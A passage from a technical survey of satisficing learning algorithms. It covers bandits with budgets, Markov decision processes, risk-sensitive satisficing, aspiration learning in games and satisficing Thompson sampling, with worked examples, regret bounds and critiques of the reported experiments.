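Scoring mixtures this way has an odd effect in one of their examples. A learner that alternates between the null arm and the paying arm collects T/2, the most the budget allows, so its standard regret is zero. But it falls 0.25 short of S in every second round, so its satisficing regret is T/8. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between them in each round has no satisficing regret until its budget runs out, although it too gets nothing in about half of the rounds. A customer of the cloud service would hardly notice the difference. Feng and colleagues say that their results also apply to the rewards of individual arms under certain convexity conditions,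 but in general the guarantee covers the mixture, not the reward in each round.

The example also shows that satisficing regret can exceed standard regret when there is a budget, which can't happen without a budget as long as S is attainable. A learner can overspend in some rounds and earn more than any mixture that stays within the budget. This surplus offsets poor rounds in its standard regret but not in its satisficing regret.

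Even when a learner uses a satisficing mixture from the start, its satisficing regret can grow with √T instead of staying constant, because it may run out of resources early. In the coin-tossing example with 10,000 rounds and 5,000 units, total consumption has a standard deviation of about 50. The learner runs out early about half the time and spends an average of 40 rounds without resources, which adds 10 to its satisficing regret. With a million rounds and 500,000 units, the average is about 400 rounds and the added regret is about 100.

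Their algorithm, SELECTwK, deals with this by setting aside a reserve on the order of √T units of each resource and treating the rest as its whole budget. It then works in stages like SELECT. If the maximizing algorithm inside it has a standard regret on the order of √t after t rounds, stage i goes as follows:

1. Run the maximizing algorithm for 4^i rounds with a proportional share of the reduced budget. Average the mixtures it played and blend in some of the null arm. The result is the candidate.
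2. Play the candidate for 4^i more rounds.
3. Keep playing it as long as the lower confidence bound of its mean reward is at least S and the upper confidence bound of its mean use of each resource is no more than the reduced budget per round. When either test fails, begin stage i + 1.

SELECT takes the arm from a random round, but that could fail here. The maximizing algorithm may alternate between choices with high consumption and high reward and choices with low consumption and low reward, so that only their average is satisficing. The average's expected consumption may still be too high, because the algorithm only has to keep its actual consumption within the budget, and that may have been low by chance. Mixing in the null arm brings consumption far enough below the limit for the candidate to pass the second test. The null arm's share shrinks in later stages, so it reduces the reward less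 and less.

With the reserve, the chance of running out of any resource is at most 1/T. Running out therefore adds at most 1 to the expected regret, even if it caused a full unit of regret in all T rounds. When S is achievable, the total satisficing regret is then constant, on the order of 1/g² for an exceeding gap g, compared with 1/g for SELECT. The regret is larger than SELECT's because the maximizing algorithm may behave like the alternating learner and fall short of S in a fixed share of its rounds. If g is very small for the given T, the guarantee allows linear regret.

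A stronger assumption restores the 1/g bound on satisficing regret. The maximizing algorithm's shortfalls in individual rounds must add up to only about √t, without letting good rounds offset bad ones. Feng and colleagues prove that an existing algorithm for K arms and d resources satisfies this assumption. With that algorithm, SELECTwK has a satisficing regret on the order of dK/g or √(dKT), whichever is smaller. If S is out of reach, its standard regret is on the order of √(dKT). These results require the budget to grow in proportion to T.

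The experiment simulates a seller who offers each of T buyers a whole-number price from 1 to 10, where a buyer accepts price p with probability 1 − 0.1p. With stock for 60% of the buyers, the best price is 5, earning an average of 2.5 per buyer. With stock for 40%, it is 6, earning 2.4. Feng and colleagues tested a reachable S of 1 and an unreachable S of 5, and varied T from 500 to 6,000. They compared SELECTwK with TS-fixed, a version of Thompson sampling for limited stock, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. SELECTwK also used TS-fixed as its maximizing algorithm. With S = 1, the satisficing regret of SELECTwK stopped rising once T exceeded 500 with the larger stock and 1,000 with the smaller one, while that of TS-fixed kept rising. With S = 5, SELECTwK had lower standard regret than TS-fixed, which Feng and colleagues attribute to SELECTwK's forced pulls of near-optimal candidates.

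These tests are easy in the same way as the earlier ones. An S of 1 is less than half the best revenue, and an S of 5 is about twice what any price can achieve. With the larger stock, any single price from 4 to 8 earns at least 1 per buyer without using stock too fast. With the smaller stock, the prices 6, 7 and 8 do. The learner therefore never needed to mix prices, and needing to do so is one of the main difficulties that a budget adds.

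The constants in the theory are also too conservative for problems of this size. For 6,000 buyers, the formula for the reserve gives about 3,300 units, more than the entire stock of 2,400 in the tighter case. With a usable budget of 0.6 units per round, the formula for blending would make the first five candidates consist only of the null arm. The simulations presumably used smaller constants, so their results are stronger evidence for the design than for the theorem.

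### When actions change the situation

In a Markov decision process (MDP), an action can earn a high reward now but leave the learner in a poor state. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2025), in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Markov Decision Processes*, study tasks that never end or reset. A policy's expected return would usually be infinite there, so they compare S with the policy's long-run average reward per step. Each step spent on a policy whose average is below S adds the shortfall to the satisficing regret, and steps spent on any other policy add nothing. A warehouse policy that has a bad week whenever it restocks is therefore acceptable if its long-run average still reaches S. However, time spent on a policy above S doesn't offset the regret from time spent on one below it.

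The learner knows the states and actions but has to learn the rewards and transition probabilities. There are finitely many states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the learner can get from any state to any other. The diameter is the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes between two states, for the pair where this number is largest. A finite diameter means the learner can recover from any mistake. *Algorithms for Satisficing in Reinforcement Learning* (Michel, 2024) analysed the easier case in which an action always leads from a given state to the same next state.

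The algorithm by Hajiabolhassan and Ortner, SAT-RL, starts by trying every action in every state at least N + 1 times, where N is the number of states. From these data it builds an estimated MDP, which it updates as it goes through the following steps again and again:

1. Compute the optimal policy of the estimated MDP.
2. If that policy's estimated average reward is at least S, play it until the learner has visited every state the policy keeps returning to.
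3. If the estimate is below S, collect N more samples of every action in every state.

A bad policy can pass the test in step 2 only if the estimates are wrong, and playing it produces new data about the states and actions it uses. The learner therefore makes this mistake only a limited number of times on average. Exploration also ends, because with enough data the best policy's estimated average almost always stays above S. The learner follows no fixed policy while it explores, so the definition of satisficing regret doesn't cover those steps, and the proof counts a regret of 1 for each.

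If the best policy's average is above S, the expected satisficing regret stays below a constant. Let A be the number of actions, g the exceeding gap and δ the distance from S down to the best policy that falls short of it. Without logarithms and a term that is usually negligible, the bound is on the order of

N² × A × diameter^3.5 / g² + N² × A × W³ × (largest shortfall) / δ²

where W is the longest finite expected travel time between two states under any policy, even a very roundabout one.

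These constants can be very large. With 10 states, 4 actions, a diameter of 10 and an exceeding gap of 0.1, the first term alone is about 126 million. Even a learner that lost a full unit of reward at every step would need 126 million steps to lose that much. The second term may be even larger. There are about a million ways to assign an action to each state, and all these policies have average rewards between 0 and 1. Unless many of these averages coincide, some policy is likely to fall just short of S, which makes δ tiny.

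The best possible bound is probably much lower. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner think that several factors in their bound, including the square of g, are artifacts of the proof. Their lower bound is only on the order of N × A/δ, which they obtained by spreading the arms of a bandit problem over the states. In the research proposal *From Satisficing to Optimization in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Ortner says it isn't even clear which properties of an MDP the best possible bound would depend on.

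A second algorithm, SAT-UCRL, is for levels that may be out of reach, and it explores with the maximizing algorithm UCRL2. Its satisficing regret is also constant if S is below the best average. If S is above the best average, SAT-UCRL's standard regret grows with T at the same rate as UCRL2's, which is √T in general and log T if the gap between the best and second-best policies is fixed. If S equals the best average, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner can't guarantee constant satisficing regret.

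SAT-RL satisfices only in deciding when to stop exploring, since every policy it plays in step 2 is the best one according to its current estimates. This probably reduces the reward it forgoes, although its standard regret can still grow linearly if it stays with a suboptimal policy that meets S. It also means satisficing saves no computation. Ortner notes that in a large MDP a program could find a good-enough policy much faster than an optimal one, but the regret guarantees would be weaker, and how to weigh speed against regret is an open problem.

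Real tasks would violate several of the assumptions. SAT-RL would try every action at the top of a staircase many times before it settled on a policy, but a delivery robot that falls down the stairs can't get back to its earlier state. Chess has far too many positions for a learner to visit each one even once. The rewards and transition probabilities also have to stay fixed, and the learner has to see which state it is in. None of the three guarantees covers the combination of changing rewards, a budget and delayed consequences, which a shop faces when it sells seasonal goods from limited stock to customers who remember last month's prices.

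## Valuing actions by distance from the aspiration level, and adjusting the level

SAT-UCB and SELECT use the aspiration level S as a pass mark. Risk-sensitive Satisficing (RS), which Tatsuji Takahashi's group at Tokyo Denki University introduced in 2016, also uses the distance between an arm's average reward and S. It gives each arm the value

value = (arm's share of all pulls so far) × (arm's average reward − S)

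and plays the arm with the highest value. RS has no confidence bounds and no random exploration.

Suppose arm A has averaged 0.4 over 15 pulls and arm B has averaged 0.2 over 5 pulls. With S = 0.6, A's value is 0.75 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.15 and B's is 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.6) = −0.10, so RS pulls B despite its lower average. With S = 0.3, the values are 0.075 and −0.025, and RS pulls A. When every average is below S, the weighting favours arms with few pulls, because a small share shrinks the shortfall. Once an average is above S, it favours arms with many pulls, because a large share preserves more of the surplus. "Risk-sensitive" refers to this switch. Biologists have seen something similar in foraging animals, which tend to prefer variable food sources when short of food and reliable ones otherwise.

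All the shares have the same denominator, so RS would make the same choices if it multiplied by the number of pulls instead. An arm's value would then be a running balance, the sum of (reward − S) over all its pulls. With S = 0.6, A's balance is −3 and B's is −2. If rewards are 0 or 1, each failure on B subtracts 0.6 and each success adds 0.4, so two failures in a row take B's balance to −3.2, below A's, and RS goes back to A.

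Each pull changes the balance by the arm's mean minus S on average, however many pulls came before it. If the mean is below S, the balance keeps falling, and it falls fastest for the worst arms. An arm's average reward, by contrast, hardly moves after many pulls, so a learner that always plays the arm with the highest average can get stuck on a mediocre arm.

### Two propositions about RS

In *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018) proved two propositions for arms with fixed means and rewards of 0 or 1. The first is that if at least one arm has a mean above S, then with probability 1 RS eventually plays only arms with means above S. If RS pulled a bad arm infinitely often, that arm's balance would fall without limit, while at least one good arm's balance would eventually stay positive. RS would then choose the good arm, so it can pull each bad arm only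 a finite number of times. The proposition gives no bound on how long this takes.

The second proposition sets S at the midpoint between the two best means, which keeps standard regret below a fixed bound. For the arms with means of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 and S = 0.7, the bound is about 16, whereas a good maximizer's regret is about 25 after 10,000 rounds and keeps growing. The Lai–Robbins lower bound doesn't apply, because the midpoint gives RS information about the means. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi call setting the level this way a type of "cheating". In a supplement, they let S move, as long as it eventually stays strictly between the two best means.

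A footnote to the second proof admits that it is approximate. The proof treats the best arm as if it had already received nearly all the pulls, and it treats the number of pulls as fixed even though that number depends on the rewards. The running balances allow an argument without these approximations, and it gives a bound on satisficing regret too:

1. Take a good arm whose mean is g above S. Its balance tends to rise, but bad luck can push it below zero. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the lowest point it ever reaches is on average at most 1/(8g) below zero.
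2. RS pulls a bad arm only while that arm's balance is at least as high as the good arm's. Once the bad arm's balance falls below the good arm's lowest point, RS never pulls it again.
3. If the bad arm's mean is δ below S, each pull lowers its balance by δ on average and also adds δ to the satisficing regret. The expected regret from this arm therefore equals the expected drop in its balance, which is at most 1/(8g), plus S for the last pull.

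Adding up the arms gives

satisficing regret ≤ (number of arms below S) × (S + 1/(8g)).

For the three arms and S = 0.5, this is about 0.9. The bound is on the order of K/g for K arms, like SELECT's, and it has no 1/δ term, so arms just below S don't make it especially large. But it grows with the number of bad arms, so it is useless for a continuous range of prices, where SELECT still works.

RS can forgo a lot of reward when several arms are good enough. In one of Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's examples, S is 0.3, one arm has averaged 0.4 over 7 pulls and another has averaged 0.6 over 2. The balances are 0.7 and 0.6, so RS plays the first arm. This choice has some justification, since two pulls are weak evidence that the second arm is above S, but each further pull tends to extend the first arm's lead. If the averages are close to the true means, RS will probably stay with the worse arm and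 lose about 0.2 per round.

Their simulations avoid this loss by always using the midpoint. With two arms whose means were 0.501 and 0.499, RS picked the better one after a million rounds in nearly all of 1,000 runs. With 100 arms, it found the best arm faster than UCB1-Tuned (a variant of UCB1) and two other rules. One of those two, identical to Simple-Sat, explores at random, and its regret rose rapidly even though it used the same S as RS. But when 100 means are drawn at random from 0 to 1, the best two differ by only about 0.01 on average, so the midpoint gave RS very precise information that UCB1-Tuned lacked.

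### The level as a prior mean

Shinriki and colleagues add S to every arm's value, which changes none of the choices, and rewrite the result as

estimate = (1 − share) × S + share × average reward.

With S = 0.6, the estimates for A and B are 0.45 and 0.50. A Bayesian learner combines a prior mean with an observed average in the same way, so S acts as the prior mean of every arm. An untried arm's estimate starts at S and moves away from it only with evidence. The prior's weight, measured in imaginary pulls, equals the number of pulls the other arms have received, which is 5 for A and 15 for B.

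In RS, unlike in ordinary Bayesian inference, the weight of an arm's prior grows when the learner pulls a different arm, so an abandoned arm's estimate drifts back towards S. Shinriki and colleagues show this with two arms whose means are 0.2 and 0.8, with S = 0.6. The learner has to alternate for 100 rounds and then chooses for itself. Calculated with the formula, the bad arm's estimate is about 0.4 after 100 rounds and 0.58 after 1,000, although the learner has kept all the data from that arm's 50 pulls. They call this "pseudo-forgetting" and suggest testing it on animals, which should value abandoned options more highly when their needs rise. They have not yet compared the model with behavioural data.

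Even with pseudo-forgetting, RS reacts about as slowly as SAT-UCB when a good arm's mean drops below S. The arm it is playing has a share close to 1, so S has little effect on that arm's estimate. RS also has to use up the positive balance the arm has built up before it reacts.

### When no arm can reach the level

If S is above every mean, all the balances fall and RS keeps switching to the arm with the highest balance. This evens out the balances, so each arm's share of the pulls becomes inversely proportional to how far its mean is below S. For the three arms, the long-run shares are as follows.

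| S | 0.3 arm | 0.6 arm | 0.8 arm | Standard regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 16% | 28% | 56% | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 22% | 67% | 0.10 |
| 0.81 | 2% | 4% | 94% | 0.02 |

RS does better than random choice at all three levels, but its standard regret grows linearly. The loss becomes small only when S is very close to the best mean.

Shinriki and colleagues tested this with eight arms in 1,000 simulations, drawing each arm's mean at random between 0 and 1. With S at the midpoint between the two best means, RS had lower standard regret than SAT-UCB+. With S fixed at 1.0, RS's regret grew linearly. If the eight means are evenly spaced, the reasoning used in the table gives a loss of about 0.22 per round, compared with 0.39 for random choice.

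They then tested a version of RS that lowers an unreachable level. While no average reaches the original level, it does the following in each round:

1. Find the arm with the highest average.
2. For every other arm, measure the evidence that it is not better than this leader. The evidence is the arm's number of pulls times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its average is from the leader's.
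3. Convert the evidence into a target ratio, e^(−evidence). RS should favour the other arm over the leader if its pulls, divided by the leader's, are below this ratio.
4. Find the level at which RS would be indifferent between the two arms at exactly that ratio. Use the highest such level over all the other arms, but never go above the original S.

For A and B with an original level of 1.0, the evidence against B is 5 × 0.092, or 0.46, and the target ratio is 0.63. B has only a third as many pulls as A, which is below the target. The level becomes 0.74, and RS pulls B. If both arms had ten times as many pulls and the same averages, the evidence would be 4.6, the target ratio 0.01 and the level 0.402, and RS would stay with A. As evidence accumulates, the level falls to just above the best average. The table shows that RS spends nearly all its time on the best arm at that level.

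With an original level of 1.0, this version had lower regret than both SAT-UCB+ and RS with a fixed level. Shinriki and colleagues give no guarantee for it. The bounded-regret result requires S to end up between the two best means, but the adjusted level can stay above both. Constant standard regret would be too much to expect anyway, because a level of 1.0 gives no information about where the best mean lies.

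### Contexts, states and neural networks

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees features such as a user's age and reading history before each choice, and each arm's mean reward depends on them. RS then needs to estimate each arm's mean reward in the current context and its share of the pulls in similar contexts. LinRS (Minami, Kono and Takahashi, 2021, *Contextual Exploration Using a Linear Approximation Method Based on Satisficing*) estimates the reward by linear regression and the share with a classifier trained on the learner's past choices.

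Minami and colleagues first built three artificial datasets with eight arms and 128 features. Each dataset had a fixed level (0.5, 0.7 or 0.9) and included only contexts in which that level separated the best arm from the rest. Over 100,000 rounds, LinRS had lower regret than LinUCB and LinTS, the linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling, on the datasets for 0.5 and 0.9 but not on the one for 0.7. On the datasets for 0.7 and 0.9, the midpoint was no longer always the best setting, and LinRS started exploiting sooner with a slightly lower S. They attribute this to regression errors, which can make a good arm seem to fall short. LinRS took about 50 seconds per run, compared with 41 for LinUCB and 177 for LinTS.

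A single fixed level causes a bigger problem on real data. One test uses descriptions of 8,124 mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom earns 5, eating a poisonous one earns either 5 or −35 with equal probability, and leaving a mushroom earns 0. Minami and colleagues set S to 4. Eating an edible mushroom meets this level, but neither action meets it when the mushroom is poisonous. Eating a poisonous mushroom has an expected reward of −15, which is 19 below S, while leaving it is 4 below. If the learner's estimates were exact, RS would settle into eating 4 out of every 23 poisonous mushrooms, or about 17%. No constant S solves this, because if S is low enough for leaving a poisonous mushroom to meet it, leaving an edible one meets it too. In the experiment, LinRS had lower regret than LinUCB throughout but beat LinTS only in the early rounds, which fits this explanation. In the other real-data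 test, where the learner recommended jokes, regret grew linearly for all three algorithms.

Ito, Takahashi and Kono (2025), in *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits*, replaced the regression with a small neural network. They tested their algorithm, NeuralRS, on an artificial dataset and on space shuttle sensor readings, from which the learner had to identify the shuttle's state. Over 10,000 rounds, NeuralRS had the lowest regret on both datasets, ahead of neural versions of UCB and Thompson sampling. A constant aspiration level suits the shuttle task better than the mushroom task. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, as is usual in such tests, any level between 0 and 1 separates right answers from wrong ones in every context, so the designer needs no special knowledge to choose it.

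The comparison also favours NeuralRS because Ito and colleagues tried four ways of estimating an arm's share and used the best one, which counts the arm's pulls in the most similar past contexts. Ignoring the context worked well on the artificial data but poorly on the shuttle data, so how a learner estimates these shares can matter as much as the network.

When actions have delayed consequences, the designer can choose a target for the whole task, but RS needs an aspiration level for every state. Shinriki and colleagues say that earlier work effectively extended RS to tabular reinforcement learning, in which the learner keeps separate records for each action in each state. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi mention a robot that used a generalized form of RS to learn giant swings.

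Tsuboya, Kono and Takahashi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Focus on Adjusting Policies to Reach Targets*, give a formula for the level in each state. Their algorithm, RS², chooses the actions for a Deep Q-Network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the return from each action. The level is

S(state) = β × target + (1 − β) × (highest estimated return of any action in that state),

where β is the fraction by which the average return of recent episodes falls short of the target. If the target is 195 and the recent average is 117, β is 0.4. In a state where the best action has an estimated return of 120, the level is 150, so no action is good enough and the agent explores. Once the average reaches the target, β is 0 and only the action with the highest estimate meets the level.

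Tsuboya and colleagues ran 100 simulations of two small tasks. In CartPole, an agent earns one point for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 200, and the target was 195. RS² improved faster in the early episodes than DQN with ordinary random exploration and stayed ahead throughout. It also beat DQN with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. The second task was a maze-like tree with 49 end points, only one of which gave a reward. RS² did better than both alternatives when that end point was hard to reach. It achieved an average return of 0.8 by the 100,000th episode and then explored less. DQN with the bonus took about 200,000 episodes to reach a similar return and kept exploring as widely as before.

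This is evidence that RS² explores efficiently, but we can learn little from it about settling for less than the best. The target in CartPole was 97.5% of the maximum, and the target of 1 in the tree appears to be the full reward. DQN also computes its estimates as if the agent will take the action with the highest estimated value in every later state. RS² therefore satisfices only in deciding how long to explore, as SAT-RL does, and it learns the policy of a maximizer.

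### Levels that move with experience

*Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) studies an aspiration level that changes over time. In its theory, a decision maker remembers the payoffs each action produced in past cases, subtracts the current aspiration level from each payoff, and takes the action with the highest sum of these differences. When the same problem comes up repeatedly, this sum equals the running balance in RS.

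A rule for adjusting the level is called realistic if, in nearly every round, it moves the level part of the way towards the best average payoff so far. It is called ambitious if the level either starts high or rises again from time to time. In the version where the level rises again, the decision maker sets it a fixed amount above the best average in infinitely many rounds, but more and more rarely. The share of rounds spent on the best action then tends to 1 with probability 1. In the version where the level starts high, the share tends to 1 with a probability that can be made as close to 1 as desired by raising the starting level.

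The table of long-run shares helps to explain why. A level that starts high and falls slowly is at first above every arm's average, so the learner tries them all. As the level approaches the best average, the learner increasingly chooses the best arm. A realistic level isn't enough on its own, because the starting point also matters. If the level starts at 0.5 and the learner happens to try the 0.6 arm first, the level rises slowly towards 0.6, and the learner may never have a reason to try the 0.8 arm. Raising the level above 0.6 makes the learner dissatisfied with that arm, so it briefly explores the others.

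These bursts continue forever and sometimes lead to bad arms, so satisficing regret measured against the original level no longer stays constant. An ambitious learner also loses its indifference to better options, and will eventually find and move to a better arm if someone adds one.

Adjusting the aspiration level turns a satisficer into a maximizer if the level ends up where only the best arm can meet it, or just above the best mean. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule does this on every problem. The adjustment by Shinriki and colleagues does it only when the original level is out of reach, because it never raises the level and lowers it only when no arm meets it. With RS², the target for the whole task stays fixed, but reaching it makes the agent a maximizer within each state. The main design choice is whether the level can rise after the learner has succeeded. If it can only fall, nothing in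 the rule makes a learner that has found a good-enough arm look for a better one.

### Aspiration learning in games

In a repeated game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other players do, so there may be no best arm for a learner to find by adjusting its aspiration level. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so two players who each maximize their payoff in the current round both defect and get 1 each.

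Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo studied satisficing players in such games in *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation* (1998). A player repeats its action if the payoff met its aspiration level. Otherwise it may switch, with a probability that depends on the shortfall. The level slowly follows the player's own payoffs and occasionally jumps by a small random amount. They proved that if the level adjusts slowly enough and the jumps are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

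Mutual cooperation lasts because it is the easiest outcome to return to. If one player defects while both levels are near 3, the other gets 0 and soon defects as well. Both then get 1, which is below both levels, so they keep switching until they cooperate again. Mutual defection can also last for a while if both levels have sunk to 1, but a small upward jump in one player's level is enough to disrupt it. The players don't need to know the payoffs or see each other's actions.

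Stimpson and Goodrich adapted this rule in 2003 for a social dilemma with any number of players and actions. Their players start with high aspiration levels, lower them gradually and pick a new action at random whenever a payoff falls short. When all players used the rule, they usually converged to an outcome that no player could improve on without making another worse off. Against selfish learners, the rule converged to the equilibrium of the one-shot game, so a satisficer didn't keep cooperating with players who exploited it. The good outcomes depend on the starting levels, because players who start with low levels are satisfied with poor payoffs and have no reason to change actions.

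Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel use "satisficing" in a different sense for stochastic games, which are Markov decision processes with several agents. An agent keeps its policy if it is within a tolerance ε of the best response to the other agents' current policies, and otherwise may switch to any other policy. A sequence of joint policies that follows this rule is a satisficing path. They proved that every starting point has a satisficing path to an approximate equilibrium in two-player games and in symmetric games with more players. For symmetric games they also gave a learning algorithm that reaches an approximate equilibrium with high probability, even though no agent sees the others' actions.

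Their tolerance, ε, is relative to the best available policy, like D in a bandit. When ε is zero, an agent is satisfied, and keeps its policy, only if that policy already maximizes its reward against the others' current policies. A dissatisfied agent is free to choose what it does next. In 2024, they and Lacra Pavel proved that in every game with finitely many players and actions, a path with ε = 0 leads from any starting point to an exact equilibrium. Their construction relies on dissatisfied players making changes that don't improve their own rewards and may reduce them.

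## Satisficing Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over the arms' possible means, so it can estimate whether an arm's mean is within a tolerance D of the best arm's. Ordinary Thompson sampling looks for the best arm, so when there are more arms than it has time to try, it keeps leaving good arms to look for better ones. Satisficing Thompson sampling avoids this by slightly changing how the algorithm picks its next arm.

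### How Thompson sampling works

William Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for clinical trials with two treatments. According to Russo, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*, researchers largely ignored it until two articles in 2010 and 2011 showed how well it performs, and companies such as Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn have since used it. In each round, the learner does the following:

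1. Draw one plausible mean for each arm from its current beliefs.
2. Play the arm with the highest drawn mean.
3. Update its beliefs about that arm with the reward.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, and the learner initially considers every mean between 0 and 1 equally likely for each arm. It has pulled arm 1 a thousand times with 600 successes, arm 2 a thousand times with 400 successes, and arm 3 five times with 2 successes. A learner that always plays the arm with the highest average would stay with arm 1 and probably never find out whether arm 3 is better. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability, given the data, that it is the best, which is about 82% for arm 1, 18% for arm 3 and almost zero for arm 2. It therefore explores mainly the arms that might still be the best.

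### Why it fails with many arms

The same property is a drawback when a great many arms might be the best. For example, a learner might face 250 arms whose fixed rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so that one pull reveals an arm's reward exactly. If the best of the first ten arms it tries has a reward of 0.95, the chance that none of the 240 untried arms is better is 0.95^240, or about 1 in 220,000. The learner therefore almost always tries a new arm next, and that arm's reward is 0.5 on average. Even if it had found an arm with a reward of 0.99, it would return to that arm only about 9% of the time. With infinitely many arms, it never plays any arm twice.

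Satisficing matters only if time is short. In an example from the tutorial, a gambler waiting for his friends doesn't know how many plays he will get. He should look for the best arm if he expects many more plays than there are arms, but settle for the best of those he tries early on if he expects fewer. A recommendation service faces a similar problem with a new user, who may leave after a few dozen suggestions from a catalogue of millions. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) makes the same point about people, whom nobody would expect to find the best of a billion arms.

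### Playing an arm that is good enough

Russo, Tse and Van Roy (2017), in *Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling*, changed the rule so that the learner prefers actions it has tried before:

1. Draw a plausible world from the current beliefs.
2. Find the best action in that world.
3. Go through the actions tried so far, starting with the earliest. Play the first one whose mean in the sampled world is within D of the best action's mean.
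4. If no tried action qualifies, play the best action from step 2.

With D = 0, this is ordinary Thompson sampling. With D = 0.05, the learner in the example stays with the 0.95 arm permanently, because no arm can give a reward above 1. Unlike an absolute level S, a tolerance can always be met, because the best arm meets it. The learner therefore doesn't need an adjustment like the one Shinriki and colleagues made for levels that are too high.

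Russo and Van Roy wrote a simpler version for an unlimited supply of arms whose means come independently from a known distribution. The highest possible mean, R*, is then known in advance. The learning target, meaning what the agent tries to find out, is the first arm whose mean is at least R* − D. In each round, the learner does this:

1. Draw a plausible mean for every arm it has tried.
2. Play the earliest of these arms whose drawn mean is at least R* − D.
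3. If there is none, play a new arm.

Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, all means are equally likely at the start, and D = 0.25, so the cutoff is 0.75. The first arm has succeeded in 2 of 6 pulls and the second in 9 of 10. The first arm's drawn mean reaches 0.75 about 1% of the time and the second's about 80% of the time. The learner therefore has about a 79% chance of playing the second arm and about a 19% chance of trying a new one. If the second arm's record improves to 18 successes in 20 pulls, the chance of trying a new arm falls to about 7%, whereas ordinary Thompson sampling would try a new arm every time.

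Preferring the earliest arms limits exploration to a few of them. If a share δ of all arms is good enough, Russo and Van Roy prove that the learner tries at most 2 + log(T)/δ different arms on average in T rounds. For δ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 94 arms. But after trying two good-enough arms, the learner tends to settle on the earlier one, even if the later one is better. Russo and Van Roy say the order itself isn't essential, and a random order would work too.

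### Discounted regret

Over an unlimited time, any permanent shortfall adds up to an infinite loss, which makes satisficing look bad by definition. Russo and Van Roy therefore use discounted regret, which multiplies the shortfall in round t by α^t, where the discount factor α is a number below 1:

discounted regret = expected sum over rounds of α^t × (best mean − reward in round t)

With a discount factor of α = 0.99, a shortfall in round 69 counts about half as much as one at the start, and the weights of all rounds add up to 1/(1 − α) = 100. The discounted regret equals the expected undiscounted regret of a learner that, like the gambler, has a 1% chance of being interrupted after each round.

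Their satisficing regret subtracts D from the best mean before taking the shortfall. Each round's shortfall from the best mean is D plus its shortfall from this lower target, so

discounted regret = satisficing regret at tolerance D + D/(1 − α).

With D = 0.25 and α = 0.99, the last term is 25, which is the total loss of a learner that always plays an arm 0.25 below the best. A larger tolerance increases this term but shortens the search.

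The trade-off is easy to calculate for infinitely many arms with fixed rewards uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The learner tries an average of 1/D arms to find an acceptable one, whose reward is on average D/2 below the best. Russo and Van Roy's derivation gives the following losses for α = 0.99.

| Tolerance D | Arms tried, on average | Loss from searching | Loss from settling | Discounted regret |
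|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary Thompson sampling) | No limit | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 24.9 | 0.5 | 25.4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 9.1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 25.5 |

The loss from settling with D = 0.25 is 12.5 rather than 25 because most acceptable arms are better than the cutoff. The satisficing regret in that row is 14 − 25 = −11, which can be negative because a surplus offsets a shortfall under this definition.

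The best tolerance depends on how much time the learner has. Russo and Van Roy show that setting the tolerance D to √(1 − α) keeps discounted regret below 1/√(1 − α), while ordinary Thompson sampling has a regret of 1/(2(1 − α)). For α = 0.99, the tolerance is 0.1, and regret stays below 10 instead of reaching 50. For α = 0.999, the tolerance is about 0.03, and regret stays below about 32 instead of reaching 500. The choice needn't be exact because every tolerance in the table cuts the loss by roughly half or more.

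### A bound based on information

Noise complicates this calculation because a single pull no longer shows whether an arm is good enough. Russo and Van Roy handle noise with a general bound that depends on how much information the learner needs and how much reward it gives up to get it.

The learner has to gather enough information to identify its target. Identifying the best of a million equally promising arms takes about 20 bits, and this number grows without limit as arms are added. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, identifying the first arm within 0.05 of the best takes only about 5.7 bits, however many arms there are. That arm is usually among the first few dozen, so the learner can ignore the rest.

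The price of information is the information ratio. For a single round, it is

(expected shortfall from the target's reward)² / (information gained about the target).

A high ratio means the learner gives up a lot of reward while learning little about its target. The ratio is lower if each round also reveals what other actions would have earned, because the learner then gets information about those actions without trying them.

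Rearranging the ratio shows that the shortfall in any round is the square root of the ratio times the information gained. The learner can't gain more information about the target than it takes to identify it, so if the ratio stays moderate, the shortfalls have to die out. Adding them up gives

satisficing regret ≤ √(average information ratio × information needed to identify the target / (1 − α²)),

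as long as the target's reward is on average within D of the best. Adding D/(1 − α) turns this into a bound on discounted regret.

The bound holds for any learner and any target, even one the learner isn't deliberately pursuing, so a designer can look for the target that makes the bound smallest. For a given average loss D, the least information any target requires is called the rate-distortion function. Russo and Van Roy took it from data compression, where it gives the fewest bits that can describe a picture or sound to a given accuracy. The analogy is incomplete because every bit is equally easy to transmit, while a learner may have to play some very bad arms to get a particular bit, so a target that requires little information can still be a poor choice.

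Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, extended the bound to reinforcement learning. An action in this setting may yield no immediate reward or information but lead to a state where the agent learns a lot, so they measure the information gained over several steps. They also warn against designing an agent to learn everything about its environment, since it could spend all its time collecting facts that don't affect its return. A good learning target takes few bits to identify and still allows a policy with low regret.

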